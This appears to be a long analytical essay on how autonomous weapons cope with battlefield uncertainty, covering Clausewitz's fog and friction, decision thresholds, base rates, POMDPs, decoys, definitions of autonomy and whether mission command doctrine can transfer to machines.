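# Battlefield Uncertainty in Autonomous Weapons and the Transfer of Military Doctrine to Machines

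## Fog of war, doctrine and autonomous weapons: the basic ideas

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Some kinds are old (navies have laid mines for well over a century), while newer ones use cameras and trained software to tell one kind of object from another. All of them act on information that is incomplete, often late and sometimes false. Soldiers have always had the same problem, and armed forces have written a large body of guidance for coping with it. That guidance was written for people, and it is an open question whether it can also serve machines, which fail in different ways.

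A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Suppose jamming has cut its radio link, so no operator can decide whether it should attack. Its camera picks up a boxy tracked vehicle on a road, moving away from the front, and the recognition software scores it as, say, 70 per cent troop carrier and 30 per cent ambulance. The battery will last six more minutes. A troop carrier is a lawful target, but an ambulance is not, and deliberately attacking one is a war crime. What the munition does next follows from choices people made earlier about how high a score is high enough to attack and what should happen when the score falls short.

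### Uncertainty and friction

Much of the vocabulary for battlefield uncertainty comes from *On War*, by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian veteran of the Napoleonic wars. It was published in 1832, after his death. Clausewitz thought that three-quarters of what a commander must consider is uncertain to some degree, and that many reports contradict each other, more are false and most are doubtful. He dismissed the textbook advice to trust only information that is certain, arguing that an officer has to go by probability and needs judgement to do it.

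Clausewitz's remark about false reports applies rather well to machines. An inexperienced officer is lucky when reports contradict each other, because the contradiction prompts a check. He goes wrong when each false report confirms the last, until the picture looks complete and he acts on it.

Friction is Clausewitz's word for whatever makes easy things hard in war. He illustrates it with a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey before night, but finds no fresh horses at the post station, then meets hills and bad roads, and ends up glad of any lodging. Each mishap is ordinary, but an army meets them everywhere because it consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion make friction worse. Literal fog is one of his examples, since it hides the enemy, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and stops a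 report from reaching the general.

The military historian Kiesling (2001) argues that Clausewitz describes two forms of friction: the physical difficulty of moving and fighting an army, and the less tangible difficulty of fear, hardship and bad information. She rejects the division into mental fog and physical friction that later readers have tended to use. The text supports her, since Clausewitz lists the difficulty of seeing things correctly among the greatest sources of friction. Her reading is also more useful for autonomous weapons, because it separates what automation might remove from what it can't. A munition doesn't tire or feel fear, which Clausewitz blamed for much of the false reporting in war, but it still faces bad weather, dead radio links and misleading images.

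A less optimistic essay by a US Air Force pilot, *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020), predicted that AI would thicken the fog of war. Decisions would have to come faster, people would have to make sense of a kind of perception unlike their own, and each side would gain new ways to deceive the other. Hughes based this forecast on experience and analogy rather than measurement. He recalled "network-centric warfare", a late twentieth-century American plan to join sensors and units in one shared picture. One commentator said it only replaced the old fog with a "fog of systems".

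The phrase "fog of war" isn't Clausewitz's, though he compared war to action in a twilight that, like fog or moonlight, makes things look grotesque and larger than they are. In the standard modern translation, he also describes most of what a commander has to weigh as "wrapped in a fog", where the English version of 1873 has clouds. *Twilight Grotesques, Aftermath Innocents*, a 2021 newsletter essay by athertonkd, traces the phrase to 1896 and to Lonsdale Hale, a British colonel and military correspondent of *The Times*. Hale used it to contrast how hard information is to get in war with how easily it comes on peacetime manoeuvres, and he applied it to the position of a commander's own troops as well as the enemy's. More recently the phrase has been used as an excuse. The Bulwark's *The ‘Fog of War’ Is No Excuse* quotes a senior US official who used it to explain why he had seen no survivors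 after a missile hit a boat, saying there was too much fire and smoke. Clausewitz concluded instead that officers need to be good at making judgements under uncertainty.

### Where the doubt comes from

Doubt about the vehicle on the road can enter at four points, and the remedies differ.

Dust, distance, vibration and darkness can all reduce the detail in a sensor's image. Because a thermal camera records heat, a red cross painted on warm steel may barely show.

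Even a sharp image may not be enough to identify an object. Some armoured ambulances share a hull with a troop carrier and differ from it by a raised roof, a marking or the lack of a gun. Recognition software can assign only the classes its designers gave it. If "ambulance" is not one of them, the software may label an ambulance a "troop carrier" with a high score.

Better sensors may not help at all with understanding what a situation means. On 29 August 2021 a US drone fired a missile at a white Corolla in Kabul. As many as six Reaper drones had followed the car for eight hours, as athertonkd recounts, while the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who had worked for an aid organisation for 14 years, made several stops and picked up passengers and cargo. The military believed a residence was a safe house of the local Islamic State branch, and the rest of what it saw that day seemed to fit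 that belief. The strike killed ten civilians, as many as seven of them children. The watchers had correctly identified a car, people and packages but misunderstood what they were doing there. This is close to Clausewitz's case of reports that confirm one another.

People made that mistake, not software, and a single case can't show how often such mistakes happen. According to the essay, this one came to light only because reporters could get to the scene. The case does show that long observation through good cameras is not enough to prevent such mistakes. The problem may be even harder for software. Hughes, writing about the neural networks of 2020, argues that people work out each other's intentions by imagining a mind like their own, whereas the networks rely on statistical correlations. Intentions matter when, for example, the crew of a troop carrier on the road is trying to surrender,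 because the vehicle still looks like any other troop carrier.

The enemy may also hide a troop carrier, fake one, or paint a red cross on one in breach of the laws of war. *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) reports that John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, pencilled a note in his copy of *On War* asking why Clausewitz wrote only of overcoming friction and never of increasing it for the other side. Recognition software can be easy to deceive. Hughes mentions engineers who needed only some daubs of paint to make an algorithm repeatedly label a small turtle a rifle. His worst case is an opponent who makes something harmless look like a valid target.

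Deception also makes test results less reliable in a way that dust and weather do not, because an opponent studies the weapon and looks for conditions in which its software fails. An error rate measured on a test range where nobody was trying to fool the sensor is therefore not an upper limit on the error rate in battle.

### Randomness and ignorance

Statisticians draw another distinction, which cuts across those four points. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that more data can't remove, and *epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that more data can remove. Suppose ambulances and troop carriers built on the same hull look identical to a given thermal camera at three kilometres. A million more training images won't separate them, because the best any software can learn is how common each one is. But if the developers had no pictures of this country's ambulances, or none taken in snow, adding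 those pictures would help.

A single score hides the difference. One common way to expose it is to train several versions of the software on slightly different data and compare their answers. Call each version's probability of "troop carrier" *p*. The total uncertainty, measured as variance, splits into two parts:

total = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* across the versions

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is the randomness, and the variance across versions is the ignorance. If ten versions all output 0.5, the randomness is 0.25 and the ignorance is zero. If five output 0.95 and five output 0.05, the combined score is still 0.5 and the total uncertainty is still 0.25, but randomness is only 0.0475 of that total and ignorance is 0.2025. In the first case, the image doesn't contain enough information to decide. The split in the second case means that the software isn't equipped to judge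 the image, which is a different and arguably more serious warning.

The method can fail because all ten versions can agree and be wrong, particularly about an object unlike anything in their training data. The boundary also depends on distance and sensor, so what is pure chance for one camera at three kilometres may be plain to see at 500 metres or with another sensor. Deception fits badly on either side of the boundary, and more pictures of a good decoy will only raise the score.

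### Doctrine, rules of engagement, tactics and orders

A human crew above the same road would have guidance of several kinds, which outsiders tend to run together.

Doctrine is a force's written and taught principles for how it fights, and it guides judgement rather than replacing it. One example is the principle that a commander should concentrate force at the decisive point instead of spreading it evenly. Another is mission command, in which the superior states the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Rules of engagement are orders that say when, where and against whom troops may use force, such as "do not fire on a vehicle unless you have positively identified it as hostile". Tactics are how units move and fight together. For example, half a platoon advances while the other half covers it. A plain order gives particular people a particular task, such as "B Company will hold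 the bridge until 0600".

The more each of these leaves to the reader's judgment, the harder it is to translate for a machine. An engineer can translate parts of an order fairly directly, as a boundary on a map or an hour after which the weapon must not attack. The rule of engagement is harder, because somebody has to decide what level of confidence, such as 70 or 99 per cent, counts as "positively identified". Doctrine is harder still, since its writers rely on the reader to notice when a principle doesn't apply.

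Clausewitz would probably have doubted that the last of these can work. He held that nobody learns friction from theory, and that an experienced officer's sense of what suits the occasion comes from practice. He compared the theorist to a swimming master who has to teach the strokes on dry land. But he was writing about people. Software is trained on recorded data and in simulation, and experiments are needed to find out how far that training carries over to a real war.

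### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual reference for the term "autonomous weapon system" is a directive that the US Department of Defense issued in 2023. Its definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote in full in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, covers any weapon that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and Lundgren and Wood point out that missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines already fit it.

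That breadth is one cause of dispute. Lundgren and Wood note that, read loosely enough, the definition covers combat dogs and human soldiers. Other definitions are far narrower. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. It has since softened the wording. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds the requirement that the weapon be able to engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this is still too broad, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill.

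The definition of an autonomous weapon matters because it determines which weapons a treaty or policy will bind, and governments have an interest in protecting their arsenals. The American policy is under revision, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what the term means.

*Autonomous Systems*, Williams and Scharre's volume for NATO, avoids part of the problem by treating autonomy as a capability that a system has within an arrangement of policies, guidance and human control, instead of as a type of machine. We can then ask how much people still do. A *human in the loop* must approve each engagement, while a *human on the loop* watches and can stop it. The following four weapons show the range of human involvement.

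| Weapon | What people decide | What happens afterwards | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Where to lay it and which ship signatures set it off | It explodes when a matching signature passes, perhaps months later | None after laying |
| Loitering munition that searches by itself | The area, the time and the class of target | Software picks the individual target | On the loop while the radio link holds, none without it |
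| Air-defence battery in automatic mode | When to use that mode and what counts as a threat | The system fires at tracks that match; the crew watches and can stop it | On the loop |
| Drone with automatic final guidance | The individual target | Software steers the last stretch, even if the link drops | In the loop for the choice of target, often none after that |

The scale ranks weapons by human involvement, not sophistication, and the mine has the least supervision of the four even though its sensor is the crudest. A weapon's place on the scale can also change with its operating mode. The same battery has a human in the loop when its crew must approve every shot, and many loitering munitions need an operator to choose the target.

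*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats the drone's kind of "last mile targeting" separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, because criticisms of one system often don't apply to another. The drone falls outside the American definition as long as an operator has picked the target. But if its tracker slips from a truck to the bus beside it, the software has in effect selected a target that nobody approved. Hughes warns that even with a human in the loop, a swarm or a very fast missile may leave so little time that approval is a foregone conclusion.

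The munition above the road has lost its link, so no human is involved any longer, and it has only a doubtful image and the instructions it took off with. Whether anyone should send such a weapon depends on three questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether the machine can detect its own uncertainty, even when the image is clear and its answer is wrong. The second is whether doctrine that people wrote for people still works when machines carry it out. The third is how armed forces have learned to use new technology in the past, and how many mistakes they made while learning.

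## Theory: deciding whether to act on uncertain information

The munition above the road can attack the vehicle, leave it alone, or use part of its last six minutes to look again. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, has a short rule for deciding between the first two options. Evaluating the third is harder, because the value of another look depends on what the weapon would do afterwards.

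### When attacking beats holding

Call *p* the probability that the vehicle is a valid target. Let *B* be how much better a correct attack is than holding fire, and *C* how much worse a mistaken attack is than holding fire. Holding then counts as zero, and attacking has an expected value of

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

which is above zero only when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

Suppose a commander decides that hitting an ambulance is 19 times as bad as hitting a troop carrier is good. Then *C* = 19*B*, and the threshold is 19/20, or 95 per cent. The software estimated a 70 per cent probability that the vehicle was a troop carrier, so the munition should not attack.

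The rule may be most useful in reverse, to find the ratio *C*/*B* = *t*/(1 − *t*) implied by a threshold *t*. An engineer who sets the software to attack at 70 per cent has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a mistaken attack is only about 2.3 times as bad as a correct one is good. Raising the threshold by only four points, from 95 to 99 per cent, increases the ratio from 19 to 99.

*B* depends on what happens if the weapon holds fire. If the target is a troop carrier driving to a depot where somebody else can deal with it later, little is lost by holding. If it is a missile that will hit a ship in twenty seconds, *B* includes the lives of the crew, and the threshold drops. *C* differs for each kind of mistake, since hitting a plywood decoy wastes a munition while hitting an ambulance kills patients and medics. Attacking therefore makes sense only if *pB* is larger than the sum of each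 mistake's probability times its *C*. The law of war also has a rule for cases of doubt, which applies however large *B* is.

### What an alarm is worth

The rule requires the probability that an object is a target, given that the detector has flagged it. Manufacturers and testers usually report instead the probability that the detector flags a known target. The two probabilities can be very different.

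Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. If it scans 1,000 objects and 1 in 50 is a target, there are 20 targets and 980 other objects. The detector flags 19 of the targets and about 20 of the others, so about 49 per cent of its alarms are correct. Now suppose only 1 object in 500 is a target. Among 10,000 objects there are still 20 targets, and the detector still flags 19 of them, but it also flags about 200 of the 9,980 other objects. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms are now correct, although the detector itself has not changed.

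The *base rate* is the share of real targets among the objects a sensor detects, and software can end up with the wrong one without anybody choosing it. Suppose developers trained a recogniser on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, and it gives a vehicle a score of 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1. Even if that score is accurate for the training mix, and laboratory tests often find that scores aren't, it is accurate only where half the objects are targets. On a road where 1 vehicle in 50 is a target, the odds fall to 19 to 49, a probability of 28 per cent. Where 1 in 500 is a target, the probability is less than 4 per cent.

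Anyone who knows the base rate can make this correction, but in war nobody has a count of the vehicles on an enemy road. The mix also changes by the hour, as when ambulances start moving after a battle. US Patriot air-defence batteries faced a severe form of the problem in Iraq in 2003, when there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky.

Asking experienced people to estimate the missing number is a weak fallback. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed judgements by some 2,000 national security officials and found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". The officials weren't estimating road traffic, but there is no obvious reason why a planner guessing the share of troop carriers would do better.

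### A second look

Odds make it easy to calculate the combined effect of repeated looks. The detector is 47.5 times as likely to flag a target as a non-target (95 divided by 2), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds that the object is a target by 47.5.

| Evidence so far | If 1 object in 50 is a target | If 1 object in 500 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.2% |
| One alarm | 49% | 9% |
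| Two independent alarms | 98% | 82% |
| Three independent alarms | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The table also shows when not knowing the base rate matters. If the base rate could be anywhere between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500, the probability after one alarm is between 9 and 49 per cent, so with a threshold of 95 per cent the weapon should hold in either case. After two alarms, the probability is between 82 and 98 per cent. That range includes the threshold, so the right choice depends on the unknown base rate.

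All of this assumes that the looks are independent. Two frames taken half a second apart by the same camera, through the same dust, are hardly independent. If whatever caused a first false alarm is certain to cause a second, and a real target is equally certain to set off the detector again, then the second alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 49 per cent.

Real sensors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the false alarms come from random noise and the other half from look-alikes that set off the detector every time. A second alarm then raises the probability that the target is real from 49 per cent to only about 65, and further alarms don't raise it any higher. Repeated alarms rule out random noise, but about one look-alike remains for every two real targets, and this detector can't tell them apart. A different kind of sensor might be able to, or the same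 camera from another angle.

In the case of 1 target in 50, with one alarm already received and *C* = 19*B*, attacking at once has an expected value of about −9.2*B*, and holding has a value of zero. If the munition looks again and attacks only on a second, independent alarm, it will attack correctly about 47 per cent of the time and mistakenly about 1 per cent of the time, which gives an expected value of about 0.27*B*. The second look is therefore worth taking if the expected loss from taking it (battery use, exposure to enemy fire, the chance that the vehicle drives into a wood) is below 0.27*B*.

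In this theory, information has value only if it could change the decision. When look-alikes are present, the same look has no value, because it could raise the munition's confidence to 65 per cent at most. That is still below the threshold, so the munition would hold fire whatever it saw.

In the column for 1 target in 500, however, a second alarm reaches only 82 per cent, which is below the threshold. A weapon that valued each look separately would wrongly stop after the first alarm, even though a third would take it well past the threshold. The weapon has to plan for the third look when it calculates the value of the second.

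### Planning several looks ahead

The general model for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A designer must specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, how likely each sensor reading is in each state, and the reward or penalty for each action. "Partially observable" means that the machine cannot observe the state directly and has only sensor readings that depend on it. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

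In place of the unknown state, the machine keeps a *belief*, which here is just a list of probabilities, one for each possible state. After it takes action *a* and gets reading *o*, it updates the list:

new *b*(*s′*) = *k* × P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × sum over *s* of [P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × old *b*(*s*)]

The sum on the right accounts for how the world may have changed since the last reading. The term before it gives more weight to states that fit the new reading, and *k* makes the probabilities add up to one. If the vehicle's identity doesn't change, the sum drops out and the formula gives the same results as the odds in the table.

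The machine then chooses the action with the highest total of the expected immediate reward and the average value of the best continuation across all the readings it might get. It evaluates looking in the same way as any other action. A look carries an immediate penalty and adds value only by improving later choices. Flying lower for a sharper picture and waiting for the vehicle to turn side-on are also ways of gathering information. In the case of 1 target in 500, a plan to attack only after two more alarms is worth about 0.07*B* before penalties. The calculation also includes the battery, because a look isn't worth taking if it leaves no time to attack.

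Exact solutions can be computed only for small problems. With three choices at each step and two possible readings after each, a five-step plan must specify a choice at 31 points, so there are more than 600 trillion possible plans. Engineers can often get a usable approximation, because attacking ends the problem early and good software discards most plans without examining them. Supplying the inputs is harder, because somebody has to know how likely each reading is in each state.

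### When the enemy chooses what the sensor sees

A POMDP treats those likelihoods as fixed, as they would be for dust or darkness, but an enemy can change them. If the enemy adds 40 decoys to the earlier example of 1,000 objects with 20 targets, and the decoys set off the detector as often as real targets do, the probability that an object is a target falls from 49 to 25 per cent after one alarm, and from 98 to 33 per cent after two.

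Under the simple threshold, the weapon should now hold every time. But nearly all of the remaining doubt concerns decoys. If each kind of mistake is assigned its own loss, attacking after two alarms is still the better choice when the loss from a wasted munition is less than about 0.29*B*. An enemy who understands the weapon's rule will adapt to it, using decoys to use up munitions if the weapon attacks freely, or making troop carriers look like ambulances if it holds whenever an ambulance is a serious possibility. Disguising troop carriers this way also makes real ambulances less safe.

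Each side's best plan now depends on the other's. Game theory has solutions for this, in which each side varies its behaviour at random so that the other can't exploit a pattern. These solutions require each side to know the other's options and aims, and to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, which makes the calculation much harder still. A more cautious approach is to plan for the most misleading readings the enemy could produce. But if the enemy is good enough at deception, no reading can be trusted, and a weapon designed to plan this way would never attack.

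The computer scientist David Parnas made a practical version of this objection in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for automated defence against ballistic missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) argues that his reasons still hold. The software would have had to tell warheads from decoys, but its designers did not know the characteristics of either. They could only make assumptions, which the enemy could falsify in battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand. Parnas pointed out that military software usually becomes reliable through repair in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

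Parnas was writing about an older kind of AI, as Lindsay acknowledges. Modern training spares engineers from writing recognition rules by hand, but they still need data on equipment the enemy may be hiding or about to change. The point about repair seems weaker for a loitering munition in a war that lasts for years, since its makers can retrain the software from month to month. It still applies to a weapon that a country holds in reserve and uses in large numbers on the first day of a war.

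### Who sets *B* and *C*

So far we have taken *B* and *C* as given. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) study a choice much like the munition's, between a safe action with the same payoff in every state and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state. They separate *prediction*, which supplies *p*, from *judgement*, which means working out the payoffs. Judgement takes effort in their model because somebody has to think through each possible state.

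A military staff can easily put a value on each situation when the only distinction is between two kinds of vehicle. But a troop carrier may also have prisoners in it, a crew trying to surrender, or a school bus beside it. Ten such yes-or-no facts make 1,024 different situations, too many for a staff to value individually before the weapon takes off.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, apply the distinction to armed forces. They argue that when a good gets cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so it should make judgement more valuable. The detector shows how this can happen. In the 1-in-500 case, one alarm gives a probability of only 9 per cent, so a commander would make the same decision with a threshold of 80 per cent or 95. Two independent alarms raise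 the probability to 82 per cent, which lies between those thresholds, so the commander must judge which one is right.

They regard setting objectives and limits, including rules of engagement, as the supreme act of judgement in war. If someone can specify a judgement in advance, one decision covers many situations, and decisions move towards the top of the organisation. With an autonomous weapon, for example, a threshold approved by one office may govern thousands of flights. If nobody can specify the judgement in advance, whoever is nearest must make a new one for each prediction, which leaves junior soldiers with more to decide.

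Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation to work best where goals are clear and data plentiful, as in logistics, and people to keep the advantage where goals are unclear and data scarce, as in strategy. Autonomous weapons fall into a third group, where the goal is clear but the data are poor. Their example of failure in this group is a false positive that leads a weapon to fire on civilians or friendly troops. They also expect a clever enemy to target judgement itself by spreading disinformation, dividing allies or changing the kind of war being fought.

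This argument draws on economics and military history, and neither author measured how any army behaves. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), adds that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war. Even though judgement is valuable, armies won't necessarily make the effort to exercise it, and an army in a hurry can accept whatever threshold the manufacturer set. The theory explains what that army gives up, but doesn't predict whether the army will consider the loss important.

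### Situations the model leaves out

A belief assigns probabilities only to the states on its list. Suppose the list contains enemy troop carriers and ambulances, but the vehicle is a captured carrier with friendly troops inside. That possibility starts with a probability of zero, and because each update multiplies the probability by a new number, it stays at zero whatever the camera shows. Designers can add a category called "something else", but nobody knows how likely "something else" is to produce a given image, and the update needs that number.

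This is the distinction Lindsay draws between risk and uncertainty. A gambler who knows the odds faces risk, whereas people in combat often don't know which variables matter. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of a book by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, notes that a careless analyst might think Tesla's plentiful data on how people drive its cars applied equally well to soldiers driving tanks. The book itself places the "sweet spot" for AI where data are rich and people have good reason to trust the predictions. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, makes a distinction more relevant to the munition's problem: asking whether a system is reliable works reasonably well when the system classifies objects, and less well when it predicts what an enemy will do.

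Lindsay thinks missing data is only part of the gap. He argues that commercial AI works because institutions create the conditions it needs. Companies share technical standards, courts enforce contracts, and people mostly behave as others expect. War breaks out where such arrangements have failed, and the participants have strong reasons to lie. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up eight conditions for successful machine learning, and Lindsay finds only one easier to meet in war, a tolerance for error (though not in a hostage rescue). Another condition is that the thing to be learned shouldn't change quickly, which AI will undermine if it speeds up war, as its supporters hope.

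The argument is stronger for command than for target recognition. Matching an image to a label is a well-defined task, and Lindsay accepts that armies can collect some training data on ranges and in exercises. He also accepts that automated weapons already work where an organisation faces a stable problem and has built routines to support them. The question for the munition is how long the problem will stay stable once the enemy has seen the weapon in use.

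Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, go further and argue that no amount of data or computing power can close the gap. They distinguish two kinds of inference. *Induction* goes from past cases to new ones. If most vehicles of this shape were troop carriers, this one probably is too. *Abduction* goes from a puzzling fact to the explanation that best accounts for it. A lone vehicle is driving slowly away from the front on a good road, perhaps because it is carrying wounded. Hunter and Bowen hold that command in war requires abduction, that machine learning performs only induction, and that neither can replace the other.

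Hunter and Bowen's description fits a recogniser that only scores images, since it cannot infer why the vehicle is driving slowly. Their claim that the description must fit all machine learning is more doubtful. Language models learn from examples and still produce explanations, and only experiments can show how good those explanations are. People also make bad abductive inferences, as the Kabul strike of 2021 showed. The ability to form explanations may therefore be necessary for command, but it does not by itself show that human commanders are safer.

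### Will better technology clear the fog?

Watts (2004), a retired US Air Force officer, argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* that friction is built into combat and that technology can only change where it occurs. This is the standard reply to the expectation that more and sharper cameras and faster computers will shrink the difficulties described so far. Watts traces friction to three sources. People have physical and mental limits, which stress makes worse. The information that matters is scattered over places and times, so some of it is always out of reach. Combat is also nonlinear, meaning that a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one.

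His best evidence for the third is a computer model that James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa published at the RAND Corporation in 1991. Two sides, Red and Blue, wear each other down step by step, and each calls in reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces reaches a set level. When Blue started with 830 troops, Red lost if it started with fewer than about 2,700 and won if it started with more, as one would expect. When Blue started with 500, Red won with 884 troops and lost with 1,623, and the winner changed back and forth between those strengths. When the modellers fixed the reinforcements in advance, regardless of how the battle went, the erratic results generally disappeared.

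The modellers warned against assuming that real war behaves like this, and Watts, who relies on the result more than they did, calls it suggestive. If the result does apply to real war, it is a problem for autonomous weapons, because the unpredictability came from decisions that reacted to the state of the battle, and these weapons are designed to react to what they sense. Automation also removes only part of the first source of friction, since people still write the software and choose the threshold.

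The strongest hopes on the other side of the debate, that battlefield uncertainty could be almost eliminated, have not held up. Watts quotes American officers of the 1990s who expected future commanders to "see and understand everything on a battlefield", and a Washington study that predicted near-perfect information for one side in a war and none for its enemy. But there is a good, more modest argument that doesn't depend on such predictions.

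This argument starts from the fact that wars are contests, so a force doesn't need certainty to win, only less uncertainty than its enemy. Better sensors supply more independent looks, and in the table two further alarms raise the probability from 9 per cent to 99.5. Faster processing gives the vehicle less time to get away during each look, so some looks that weren't worth taking before become worthwhile. If one side can pass its threshold in ten seconds and the other needs a minute, the first will usually shoot first, however uncertain the battle seems to both. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security, robots and electronic warfare are making operations so fast and complex that advanced AI should help shape commanders' decisions if the United States is to keep its edge. The alternative is to rely on a tired human staff with the overconfidence already described.

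Watts concedes a good deal of this. He thinks that whether technology reduces total friction matters less than whether it shifts the balance between the opponents. During the 1991 Gulf War, two prototype American radar aircraft tracked vehicles over large areas of ground, and he calls the view they provided "truly breathtaking". He also judges that the winners of that war faced about as much friction as the Germans did when they overran France in 1940. He offers the comparison as proof that friction persists, but it supports the opposing argument at least as well, because both armies won despite plenty of friction.

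The objection to the argument from speed is that it leaves out understanding. Armed forces often describe decisions using John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and in popular versions the faster side wins. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) points out that Boyd put most of the weight on orienting, by which he meant the experience and context that give observations their meaning. A weapon that has misread the situation does not benefit from going through the loop faster, and may only carry out the wrong attack before anyone can stop it.

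Another limit is that the threshold formula doesn't include the enemy's uncertainty. An army may see twice as well as its opponent and still be wrong in half its alarms, and the people in the ambulance are no safer because the other side sees even less. Relative advantage can affect the threshold only through *B*, when holding fire means being hit first. For a ship under missile attack, a high *B* justifies a lower threshold. But if both sides field faster weapons, *B* rises for both, and each has a reason to attack on weaker evidence than before. The case for winning by relative advantage is therefore much stronger in a duel between armed forces with few bystanders than on a road that ambulances also use.

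## Theory: which assumptions of human doctrine fail for machines

Suppose four soldiers with an anti-tank missile are watching the same road as the munition, with orders only to stop enemy armour from using it. They have been given no threshold for firing and no list of vehicle classes. If a troop carrier appears with stretchers strapped to its roof, they will probably hold fire, although nobody mentioned stretchers. Doctrine relies on soldiers to interpret their orders in this way, whereas a machine has only what its developers and operators put into it.

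### What soldiers bring to an order

Soldiers usually know what a task is for. If they are watching a road to protect a supply depot, they will also watch the farm track beside it. A machine instead has a target class, an area and a time limit, or a score that its software is designed to increase. Someone has to work out in advance what the purpose implies for each of these, for example that the area must include the farm track.

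Soldiers can use common sense in cases nobody foresaw, such as a tank on the back of a recovery lorry or a crew waving a bedsheet. Recognition software has a list of classes and perhaps a default action for anything that scores low on all of them. Choosing that default becomes part of writing doctrine, and the right choice for a road may be wrong for a ship under missile attack. A language model could supply some of the missing knowledge, because it has been trained on a lot of text about surrender. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that such models are prone to "novel failure modes" and vulnerable to manipulation, so a weapon that relied on one could fail in ways its testers did not foresee.

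Armies also plan for soldiers getting tired and frightened. Sentries change every few hours, and attackers fire at a trench partly to make the defenders keep their heads down. A machine needs charging and repair instead of sleep, and fire that misses has no effect on it. But tiredness and fear are also useful warnings. A crew that has driven for twenty hours can report that it isn't fit to go on, and a nervous driver slows down before a blind corner. A camera with dust on its lens gives no warning unless an engineer has built in a check. Commanders therefore have to schedule tests instead of relying on people to notice their own condition.

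Self-preservation shapes tactics on both sides, since soldiers tend to leave a hopeless position and expect the enemy to do the same. A machine stays until its rules require it to withdraw, and the priority given to its survival depends on how much its owner values it. Someone has to set that value beforehand, and the choice affects when the machine opens fire.

A soldier who gets a strange order can ask whether the officer means it, and can refuse one that is plainly unlawful. A machine's nearest equivalents are a rule that makes it request confirmation, which doesn't work if the radio link is down, and a prohibition written in advance. The instructions have to be questioned before launch, so a staff needs someone whose job is to look for problems in them.

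Doctrine writers can also assume that soldiers make different mistakes from one another. If one member of a missile team mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, another may well correct him. Four copies of the same program will give the same answer when given the same image, and their agreement will look like confirmation even when the answer is wrong.

### The seven principles of mission command

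Mission command is a good test case because it leaves so much to the subordinate. Mark McCallum (2019), writing for the Australian defence website The Forge, traces it to Prussia's defeat by Napoleon, after which the Prussians developed what became known as *Auftragstaktik*. The US Army made it official doctrine in 2003 and now lists seven principles for it. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), the security scholar Robert Bunker asked whether each principle could apply to armed robots, starting from the premise that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human C2" (command and control). Viher (2020), a Croatian brigadier, sets out Bunker's reasons in a review. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reassesses six of the seven principles and is more optimistic than Bunker.

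| Principle | What it requires of people | Bunker's verdict | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Doing the task well | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | Confidence in both directions | No | No |
| Shared understanding | A common view of the problem and purpose | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Grasping the purpose and the desired end state | Partly | Yes |
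| Mission orders | Working from a stated result, without a set method | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Acting without new orders, within the intent | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Taking a risk that the purpose justifies | Yes | Yes |

Competence is the easiest of these to establish in a machine, because testers can measure how often it does its task correctly. But the measurement holds only for conditions like those of the test. A driver who has qualified on one lorry can usually drive another, whereas a recognition system that works well in summer may fail in snow. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020), a monograph by a US Air Force major studying at Fort Leavenworth, adds that a weapon that people cannot supervise needs much more testing than one with a person close by.

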